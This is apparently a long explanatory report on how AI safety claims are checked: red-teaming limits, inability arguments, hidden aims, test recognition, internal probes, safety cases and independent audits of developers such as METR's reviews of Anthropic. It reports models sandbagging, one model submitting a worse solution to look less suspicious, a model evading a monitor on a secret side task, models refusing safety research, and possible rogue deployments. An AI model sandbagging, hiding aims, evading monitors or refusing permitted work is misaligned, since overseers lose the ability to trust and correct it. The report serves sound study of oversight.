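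The claim that a safeguard works is harder to establish because some people will be trying to defeat the safeguard. The usual evidence is adversarial testing, or red-teaming, in which a developer invites people to attack the system. The results will overstate the protection if real attackers are more skilled or more patient than the invited ones. Developers often use several safeguards together. Two filters that each stop 90 percent of attacks would together stop 99 percent if their failures were independent, but only 90 percent if the same attacks fooled both.

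A safeguard that passes its tests works only if it is also running. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that one of its safeguard classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. Red-teaming a classifier would not normally reveal such a gap. Finding one requires continuous checks on what the classifier covers in real use.

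### Claims that something is absent

Developers sometimes argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability. Their evidence for this inability argument is that they tried to get the model to display the ability and failed. But they may have failed only because they did not find the right prompt or tools, or because the model was sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability).

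Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its model Claude Mythos Preview, shows how hard it is to establish that a test score reflects a model's full ability. In one test, the model had to complete a secret side task while a monitor watched for it. When it wrote out long reasoning, it succeeded unnoticed about 3.8 percent of the time, while earlier models almost never did. Anthropic tried to raise the score with better prompts and with a version trained to comply with harmful requests, but neither helped much. It did not train the model for this task, partly because training against the monitor might have produced unrealistically good results, so it could not rule out sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. It thought sandbagging unlikely because the score fitted the trend across earlier models. But in a separate evaluation, the model once had several unfairly good solutions and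 deliberately submitted a worse one to look less suspicious.

Tests of inability also become less informative as models improve, because when a model passes nearly every task, the results show very little about what it cannot do. ai.rud.is reports that by August 2026 this had happened to Anthropic's best tests of whether its models could automate research. The argument that a model is safe then rests more on judgement, which outsiders may not share. In May, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its finding that the risk of catastrophe from such automation was very low.

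The hardest claim to establish is that a model has no hidden aim, a goal it pursues but conceals from its developer. AISI looked for signs of one by having four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company, where they could sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed sabotage by any of them. But the models often refused to do the research, which left testers with no work to inspect. The models could also tell tests from real use, so a model with a hidden aim might have behaved well only because it recognised the test.

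### The argument that behavioural tests cannot establish absence

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, turned this worry into a general argument. It has four premises:

1. Laws and official guidance increasingly call for evidence that models have no hidden objectives, will not escape human control and have limited power to cause catastrophe.
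2. The evidence they accept comes mostly from behavioural tests, which record what a model does.
3. A model that hides a property during tests leaves the same record as a model that never had it.
4. Evidence that would be the same whether a claim was true or false cannot establish the claim.

Behavioural tests cannot establish the absence of a hidden aim, however well researchers design them. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence does not support the conclusion people draw from it. A fragile claim may still be true. They accept that behavioural tests are adequate for many other claims, including claims about bias and the presence of a capability.

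The fourth premise is hard to dispute. The third is true only of a model that recognises tests and hides its aim in all of them. A model that revealed its aim once in a hundred tests would leave a different record, as long as the testers ran enough tests and noticed. The argument therefore shows that behavioural tests cannot rule out a perfect deceiver, but not how likely one is.

To test the first two premises, Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, guidelines and other governance instruments. For each one, they compared the model access needed to produce the evidence it accepts with the access independent evaluators can normally get. They call the difference the audit gap. Their scale of access runs from querying the model, through reading the developer's documents and seeing some of the model's internals, to full access to the model and its training. They rated an instrument green if evaluators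 already had enough access, amber if special arrangements with the developer could close the gap, and red if the necessary access did not yet exist at scale.

None of the 21 was rated fully green. Sixteen were amber and three were red, including California's SB 53, while a United Nations resolution received no rating. Singapore's AI Verify scheme was rated highest, between green and amber, because it mostly tests for specific properties such as bias and robustness. A government can therefore narrow the gap between what it asks developers to prove and what evidence can establish by asking them to prove less.

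These ratings involve a lot of interpretation. SB 53 and South Korea's AI Basic Act both accept behavioural tests and documents, but SB 53 is rated red and the Korean law amber. The red rating rests on Seth and Sankarapu's inference that the risk summaries SB 53 requires mean little unless the developer can show that a model has no hidden objectives. They checked only four of the 21 instruments against the original legal text. They also concede that many laws deliberately require a documented process because nobody can guarantee the outcome. But people who hear that a company has complied with a safety law may still assume that someone has confirmed its model is safe.

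### How often models recognise tests

What safety tests can establish depends heavily on whether models can tell when they are being tested. Li and colleagues, some of them at AISI, showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model several questions about whether a record came from a test and combined the answers into a score. In random pairs of one test and one real interaction, the models gave the test the higher score 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The newest model from each of the three companies in the study did better than its predecessors.

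These figures may overstate how often models recognize tests unprompted, because the researchers asked them directly. But the figures would be too low if a model hid that it recognized a test, which the method cannot detect. The real interactions came from public collections and may not resemble a company's own traffic. How test-like a conversation seemed also depended partly on which model had written it.

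The evidence is mixed on whether models that recognise a test behave differently because of it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews work in which researchers changed how far models seemed to believe they were in a test. This altered their safety-related behaviour by amounts that varied between models. Models that mention being in a test also refuse more requests and get inflated safety scores, according to studies that *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites. But another study found that adding or removing such remarks had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research suggesting that recognising a test, acting on that knowledge and controlling it are separate abilities,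 so a model that is good at the first may be poor at the others.

A model that recognizes it is being tested can also look more dangerous than it is, because it may misbehave if it thinks nothing real is at stake. That belief can be wrong. Anthropic reported four incidents in which the instructions for a hacking exercise described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the open internet.

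According to *A Calibrated Instrument*, one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment, meaning how well its aims match its developer's intentions, because the model seemed to recognise the tests. Li and colleagues recommend publishing each safety test's results with a measure of how recognisable the test is.

### What partial evidence is worth

Evidence that cannot settle a question may still change the odds, which is the natural reply to Seth and Sankarapu. Suppose that, before any testing, a model has a 5 percent chance of having a hidden aim. Each test would expose an ordinary model with such an aim half the time, and would never raise a false alarm. But a share *q* of models with hidden aims are skilled enough to evade every test. After *k* clean tests, the chance that the model has a hidden aim is

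0.05 × (*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.5ᵏ) / [0.05 × (*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.5ᵏ) + 0.95]

| Clean tests | No model can evade every test (*q* = 0) | One in five can (*q* = 0.2) | All can (*q* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 2.6% | 3.1% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 1.0% | 5% |

Seth and Sankarapu's argument applies to the last column, where testing achieves nothing. If one in five can evade every test, testing cuts the risk to about a fifth of its original level, but even a thousand more tests would not reduce it much further. A 1 percent risk might be acceptable for a customer service chatbot but not for a system with access to a power grid, which could do more harm. To get below 1 percent, a developer needs evidence that a skilled deceiver could not fake so easily, or evidence that *q* is small.

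Developers try to show that *q* is small by measuring how well their models can keep secrets and act unnoticed. For example, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a password to keep secret and found that it could not reliably do so in long conversations. Most of Anthropic's other evidence depends on this kind of result, because good behaviour is more reassuring in a model that is bad at hiding bad behaviour. As models become more capable, the same clean record will be weaker evidence of safety.

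### Measurements inside the model

Researchers can also look for a hidden aim in a model's internal computation. A linear probe is a simple program that learns to recognise a pattern in the numbers a model computes. Seth and Sankarapu cite a 2025 study in which probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. In another experiment, teams competed to discover an objective that researchers had trained into a model. Teams with tools for examining its internals did much better than a team without access to the model's data.

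If only one response in 1,000 were deceptive, even a probe this accurate would raise about ten false alarms for every genuine one. That is good enough for choosing which responses to investigate, but not for concluding that a model is deceptive. A probe can also give correct results by detecting something other than deception, and a developer could train a model to avoid triggering the probe without making the model any safer.

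Seth and Sankarapu therefore propose combining three kinds of internal evidence. Evaluators would use a probe, disable parts of the model to see which ones its safe behaviour depends on, and compare the model before and after safety training. They admit that this might only replace one fragile kind of assurance with another. In that case, they say, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to prove.

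Internal methods can also reduce the problem of test recognition. Anthropic suppressed the patterns inside Mythos Preview associated with recognising a test, then reran its behavioural tests. The model became modestly more likely to cooperate with harmful instructions, which suggests that the ordinary tests had made it look somewhat safer than it was. Deception and power-seeking changed little. This is mildly reassuring about these more serious kinds of misbehaviour, though less so if the suppression left some test recognition intact.

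Few outsiders can use any of these methods at present, because they need access to the model's internals that developers seldom grant.

### Building a safety case

Engineers in other industries often have to combine several imperfect sources of evidence. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case for this purpose in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In a safety case, the people responsible for a system use evidence to argue, step by step, that it is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases commonly separate claims, evidence and the arguments that link them. Good ones also list defeaters, which are reasons a step in the argument might fail.

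A short safety case might claim that company X can use model M to write software for a year with an acceptably low risk that M secretly plants a flaw that does serious damage. That claim could rest on three sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Stated doubt |
|---|---|---|
| M is unlikely to try (2% chance) | No attempts in simulated tasks or three months of monitored use | M may recognise the simulations, or wait for a better opportunity |
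| Reviewers would miss few attempts (10%) | They caught 90 of 100 flaws that staff had planted | M may hide flaws better than the staff did |
| A missed flaw might do no serious damage (50% chance that it does) | M cannot reach payment systems, and the company keeps backups | Someone may later give M wider access |

The argument is that serious damage requires all three protections to fail, so the risk is 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.50, or 0.1 percent. No single piece of evidence could support a figure that low. But multiplying the numbers assumes that reviewers would catch 90 percent of the flaws planted by a model with a hidden aim. The models most likely to get through the simulations with such an aim are also the most likely to fool reviewers. If half the risk of an attempt came from models so skilled that reviewers would miss 80 percent of their flaws, the overall miss rate would be 45 percent and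 the risk would be 0.45 percent, 4.5 times as high.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets out a much longer safety case for an imaginary company. The method's strength is that the case also relies on oversight and other safeguards, so many of the doubts the paper lists matter less than they would in an argument based only on a model's inability to cause harm, where they would be fatal. Its weakness, which the paper also lists as a doubt, is that two of the claims rest on the same kind of test, so they do not support each other as independent evidence would.

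Feakins and colleagues object more broadly to how AI researchers use safety cases. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. AI safety cases tend to start with a finished model and argue that nobody has found anything seriously wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues warn that this could lead to "paper safety", in which the company uses the document merely to approve a decision it has already made. They would criticize the case in the example for leaving out how the developer trained M and whether that training could have rewarded dishonesty.

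### Safety cases that developers have published

Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview has the same basic structure as the example. To do harm, the model would have to attempt something harmful and succeed, so half of the argument covers its aims and the other half covers monitoring and security. For the first half, Anthropic considered the behaviour of earlier models, its monitoring of training, tests for misaligned behaviour and its staff's use of the model. It concluded that the risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic also partly covered training, and admitted that an error had let the training process reward or penalise the model's written reasoning in 8 percent of episodes. Google's accidental penalty showed how such an error can make a model's reasoning a worse guide to what it is doing.

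Anthropic relied heavily on monitoring real use, where a model gains no advantage from recognising tests. But everyday work rarely includes the strange or extreme situations in which a model might misbehave, and a model could wait months before misbehaving. Monitoring is also better at catching repeated misconduct than a single act. If it detects one attempt in five, it has an 89 percent chance of detecting at least one of ten attempts, but only a 20 percent chance of catching a model that acts once.

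In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, as "very low but not negligible". METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report and agreed with the rating, but found several of the supporting claims weak. It doubted that Anthropic's tests were sensitive enough, partly because the model might have recognised that it was being tested and partly because the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour.

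METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That evidence became available only after release, so a safety case that the public could rely on before a release could not include it.

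## Independent audits of AI developers

METR could judge Anthropic's sabotage report properly only because Anthropic let it read an unredacted version. Members of the public will not get that access, so they need someone credible to look on their behalf. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, is a detailed proposal for outside experts to do this. They would use deep access to non-public information to check a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. The paper's first author, Miles Brundage, also led the 2020 report on verifiable claims. Some of his co-authors work for METR and other evaluators that would probably carry out the audits, so they are partly arguing for their own profession.

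### Why publication is not enough

Developers have good reasons to keep some safety evidence secret, because it could help attackers or rivals. But secrecy can also hide careless work, since readers of a published summary usually cannot tell whether the developer softened or left out unwelcome results. Tests of the public product reveal little about models that a developer keeps for internal use or gives to selected customers with fewer safeguards.

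Outside evaluators could not fill these gaps in 2025. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most had only the access of an ordinary user. They worked under confidential contracts, usually tested one model at one point in time, and sometimes were not named in the developer's documents. Still, government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems that developers addressed before releasing the models.

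### What auditors would examine

The proposed audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. They would examine the whole company, because an auditor who assesses one system correctly can still misjudge the risk the company poses.

An AI system can pass an audit and still be dangerous. The audited model may be the best controlled of the many versions a company runs. A small change after the audit, such as a looser filter or access to a new tool, may make the system more dangerous. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as part of a program that chains many of its actions together. Safeguards on a public product also offer no protection if a thief copies the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and runs the model without those safeguards.

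Auditors would study a company's computing hardware and management as well as its models. They might find a large training run in the records of computing power that the company had not mentioned, or learn from interviews that staff ignore a written policy. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would draw a negative conclusion from the refusal, as financial auditors do.

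Each audit certificate would name the model version and settings it covered, and would lapse or drop to a lower grade if these changed materially. Auditors might review slow-changing matters, such as safety culture, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would monitor the model's everyday behaviour for changes.

### Four levels of assurance

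*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support. The levels do not grade safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. The dates and costs in the table are the proposal's rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors take on trust | When feasible | Cost |
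|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Most of what the company tells them | Already | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to models' internals, samples of logs, safety cases, decision records, staff in several departments | That the areas they sample are typical, and that the company is not actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
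| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, training data and safety decisions, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Perhaps early 2027, with large investments | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | That nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks | Perhaps late 2027, with large investments | Several million dollars a year |

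At AAL-1, auditors might report that they tested a system for three weeks and found no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they could also repeat the company's own tests and confirm that it followed its release procedure. Audits at both levels can catch mistakes and sloppy work, but a company that tried to deceive its auditors would probably succeed.

Suppose a company has 200 records of release decisions, and ten show that managers skipped a required check. Auditors who pick 30 records at random have an 81 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten. If the company picks the 30 records, it can leave out all ten. Auditors at AAL-2 can insist on choosing the sample, but they cannot be sure that the company has shown them all 200 records. At AAL-3 they would have continuous access to internal messages about safety and could watch managers make major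 decisions, so hiding a record would be much harder.

The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult at present and AAL-4 as infeasible. AAL-4 is meant for uses such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat. So for now, an audit can show that a developer has probably not made certain mistakes, but it cannot rule out fraud.

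Many people believe that a clean financial audit means there was no fraud, although auditors promise much less. An announcement that an AI company had "passed an independent audit" would invite the same misunderstanding unless it stated the level of assurance and explained what that level means.

### METR's reviews in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, has come closest to carrying out independent audits of AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts METR's review of an Anthropic sabotage report among the first at AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1).

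In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. The argument relied partly on a staff survey. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including the results of METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR's assessment of that evidence matters more than its agreement with the conclusion for deciding how far to trust Anthropic's next report.

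Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents.

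METR's most detailed study of a single company examined the speed of AI research at Anthropic. Its team spent 11 weeks on the study between August and October, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed employee surveys, records of computing power and staffing, and performance data for released and unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

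The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. The one-sentence summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, but omits the range and the restriction to well-defined tasks.

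This work resembled an AAL-2 audit in length and number of interviews. But it addressed one question rather than the company's overall safety, and METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

### Evidence that only the auditor can see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

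Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since competitors would want details of a faster way to do AI research. Withholding those details could also have a safety benefit if a general speed-up in AI development would be dangerous. But a company could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing, and readers have no way to tell whether it is doing so. They must rely on METR's judgement that the redactions do not make its account misleading. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

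An auditor's access is valuable even when the public cannot share it. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR had read. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private report pointed to a factor of 1.97.

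METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement may have been accurate, but it made the company sound further from the threshold than its own staff thought it was. A reader with only the public report could not have compared the statement with the staff's view.

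### Promises to hire auditors

On September 29, 2026, several AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it would involve internal risk reviews and external auditors (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other".

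The accord originally had no deadlines. The White House published some on December 3 after meeting the six signatories: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team "to monitor model safety" by December 31, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are also to announce a plan for technical safety controls by that date, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. Each company will aim for an independent board committee to meet by the January deadline to review compliance.

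As Stan (2026) pointed out on December 6 in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, all of this remains voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The published deadlines also do not specify what the auditors may see, which standard they will apply or whether anyone outside the company will read their findings. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm for a three-week AAL-1 review or by agreeing to give several teams full access for years.

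Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the November 9 Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but that the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The phrase "where appropriate" lets a signatory decide that outside testing is not appropriate for a particular model.

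Anthropic has gone further on its own. In October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. It says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Employee-like access could bring audits closer to AAL-3, but only while Anthropic chooses to grant it.

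### Who pays the auditor and who chooses it

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. Suppose an audit firm earns $1 million a year from a developer, expects to keep the contract for another five years, and discovers a serious flaw. If reporting the flaw raises the chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points, reporting it costs the firm an average of $2 million (0.4 × $5 million). If the firm would lose $10 million in other business when caught hiding the flaw, then hiding it is more profitable on average as long as the chance of being caught is below 20 percent.

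More generally, if *V* is the value of the contract, *q* the added chance of losing it, *L* the penalty for dishonesty and *d* the chance of discovery, honesty pays when

*dL* > *qV*

Most rules on auditors are meant to raise *d* or *L*, for example by inspecting audits or revoking licences. If someone other than the developer chooses the auditor and pays it a fixed fee, *q* falls to zero. The auditor then gains nothing by hiding the flaw, even if discovery is unlikely. Many honest auditors would report the flaw anyway, but the public should be able to rely on the system even if some auditors are dishonest.

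*Frontier AI Auditing* cites the collapses of the energy trader Enron and the payments company Wirecard as warnings about auditors that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. It recommends that payment never depend on an audit's findings, but notes that this is not enough if the auditor still hopes for more work. It calls on developers and auditors to make progress towards other ways of paying by the end of 2026. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

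Other professions often consider an auditor's independence threatened if one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees. Frontier AI has too few companies for auditors to stay under such a limit easily. A firm that audited only the six signatories of the White House accord, for equal fees, would receive about 17 percent of its income from each. It could stay under the limit by taking on other work, but consulting for the same developers would create a new conflict of interest.

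### Auditors who need access

METR mostly avoids the conflict of interest that arises when a developer pays its auditor. It relies mainly on donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and does not take donations made by or at the direction of frontier developers' employees. However, it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies it assesses and needs their permission to do its work. An evaluator can be as reluctant to lose access as a commercial auditor is to lose a contract.

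METR described how this dependence affected its spring pilot. Companies could withdraw silently at any point before they approved the release of their information, so the public would not have known if a fifth company had joined, disliked the findings and left. Companies could also redact non-public details, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. To maintain good working relationships, METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported nor especially relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. However, participants could not veto the final report, which was an improvement on earlier agreements.

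Safety organisations and AI developers also have close ties. Olson (2026) writes in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that many safety organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff, accept free use of the companies' models, and take money from funders concerned with existential risk. Sceptics in the industry told him that METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic would make it unacceptable to Anthropic's competitors. Some people with connections in Washington are considering whether to set up rival evaluators, but these might have political ties instead of social ones.

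*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not independent enough, has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

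METR has publicly said that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and that the company had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, which partly answers the charge of bias. But outsiders cannot see what METR chose not to publish. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies, he compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Unlike a bank, which cannot remove its supervisors, an AI company could end its agreement with METR.

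Strict rules on personal ties might leave too few competent auditors, because many people who understand frontier models well have worked for a developer, and some still own its shares. *Frontier AI Auditing* would so bar only lead auditors from owning shares in the audited company and require everyone else to disclose theirs. A recent employee might also join an audit as a specialist with a narrow task. This compromise seems reasonable for technical work such as reproducing a test, but it is less convincing for judging whether former colleagues are honest.

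### The disputed dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also need staff who will talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company and the researchers disagree about the reason. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation found the researchers had broken its policies on handling sensitive information.

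The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Korbak and Balesni were also listed first on the 2025 paper that called readable reasoning a "fragile opportunity".

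Outsiders cannot tell from these statements which account is right. OpenAI may have had a legitimate reason to discipline staff who mishandled confidential information, because developers will not open their files to auditors if secrets leak. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who are unsure what they may say to an evaluator will probably say less. An auditor at AAL-2 relies on interviews to find out whether staff follow the company's written policies, and could mistake employees' silence for evidence that they do.

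Audit agreements could reduce this risk by stating in advance what employees may tell auditors and forbidding punishment for such disclosures. *Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes protected channels for whistleblowers, with rewards for those who reveal concealed information. If a dispute like the one at OpenAI arose, an outside body could compare the employees' conduct with a published rule.

### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

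The best evidence on auditor independence comes from a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Plants there had to have their pollution audited each year, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves.

The researchers moved 233 of the plants to a new system. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians measured the pollution again at a random sample of plants to see whether the auditors had told the truth. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

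Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate pollution, but the independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests that they had invented numbers that would pass. Of every 100 plants, auditors passed 93, and at least 52 of those, more than half, were over the limit.

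Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The more truthful audits also led plants to cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters.

The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and bonuses for accuracy together, so its results don't show how much each contributed to the improvement. The formula suggests that these changes reinforce each other, because random assignment and central payment lower *q* while repeat measurements raise *d*.

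AI audits would be harder to reform in this way. A technician can remeasure a chimney's emissions and get a definite answer, but two competent auditors may disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its developer. Gujarat also had a large supply of auditors and a regulator with legal power over the plants. A frontier developer might reasonably object to showing its most valuable secrets to a randomly assigned firm, especially one that also worked for a rival. Even so, the White House accord has each company hire its own auditor, which is close to the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

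### Private auditors, government institutes and an overseer

Government institutes do not need a developer's fees and can use classified information about threats. But *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that most governments struggle to recruit and retain enough experts and to keep up with rapid changes in AI. It also warns against giving one institution too much power over AI, since governments already write and enforce the rules. Where access is voluntary, a government institute depends on a developer's goodwill, much as METR does. In the United States, the results might also do little to persuade supporters of the party out of power, who have low confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI.

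The proposal therefore favours private auditors under public supervision. Its model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to supervise the auditors of listed companies. An AI version would be a non-profit body that accredits auditors, examines their work and can revoke their accreditation. The government would have the final say on its standards.

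| | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private auditor hired by the developer | Can bring in specialists quickly | Depends on the developer for fees, access or both |
| Government institute | Needs no fees from developers and can use secret intelligence | Struggles to keep experts, and may lose credibility when power changes hands |
| Private auditor supervised by an overseer | Faces penalties for lenient or dishonest work | Remains open to conflicts of interest unless the overseer also controls appointment and payment |

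Financial auditing still suffers from conflicts of interest despite its oversight board, partly because companies pay their own auditors. An AI overseer could adopt more of the Gujarat design by collecting a levy from every developer and assigning accredited firms to them. Because there are so few frontier developers, it could rotate a small number of vetted firms instead of choosing at random, and let a developer object to a firm with a direct tie to a rival. The overseer would need a law requiring developers to open their records, because otherwise a company could refuse any auditor it disliked.

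The overseer could check auditors' work by repeating some of their tests, as the technicians did in Gujarat, or by giving them models with planted faults. This would catch an auditor that had never run a test or had misreported the result, but it would be less useful for judging whether the auditor had chosen the right test. Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing has run ahead of the science, because developers do not yet make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. An overseer could therefore punish auditors for dishonesty well before it could settle good-faith disagreements between them.

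## Technical methods for checking claims without revealing secrets

The auditor of a secret model has to trust the developer to supply the right model, and the developer has to trust the auditor not to leak it. Suppose a company announces that model M complied with fewer than 5 percent of test T's 1,000 requests for help with a biological weapon. The company will not hand over M because a rival or a thief could use a copy, and the tester will not hand over T because the company could train M to refuse those exact requests. Cryptography and specialised hardware let outsiders check parts of the claim while M, and in some cases T, stays secret.

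### Fingerprints of the model and the test

A company can commit to a model M by publishing a fingerprint of it. The company makes the fingerprint by running the file containing M through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one number in the file changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. The string reveals practically nothing about the file. If the company later shows M to a court or an auditor, they can recompute the string to confirm that they have the right model. The tester can publish a fingerprint of T in the same way.

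A fingerprint stops the company from switching models unnoticed after the test, though it isn't evidence of how M behaves. It also makes a safety claim more precise by tying it to a single version of a model, since a product name can cover several.

### Testing inside sealed hardware

Some processors can set aside an enclave, a sealed area with encrypted memory that even the computer's owner should be unable to read or alter. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement showing which software ran in the enclave. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use these features to test a secret model on a secret test:

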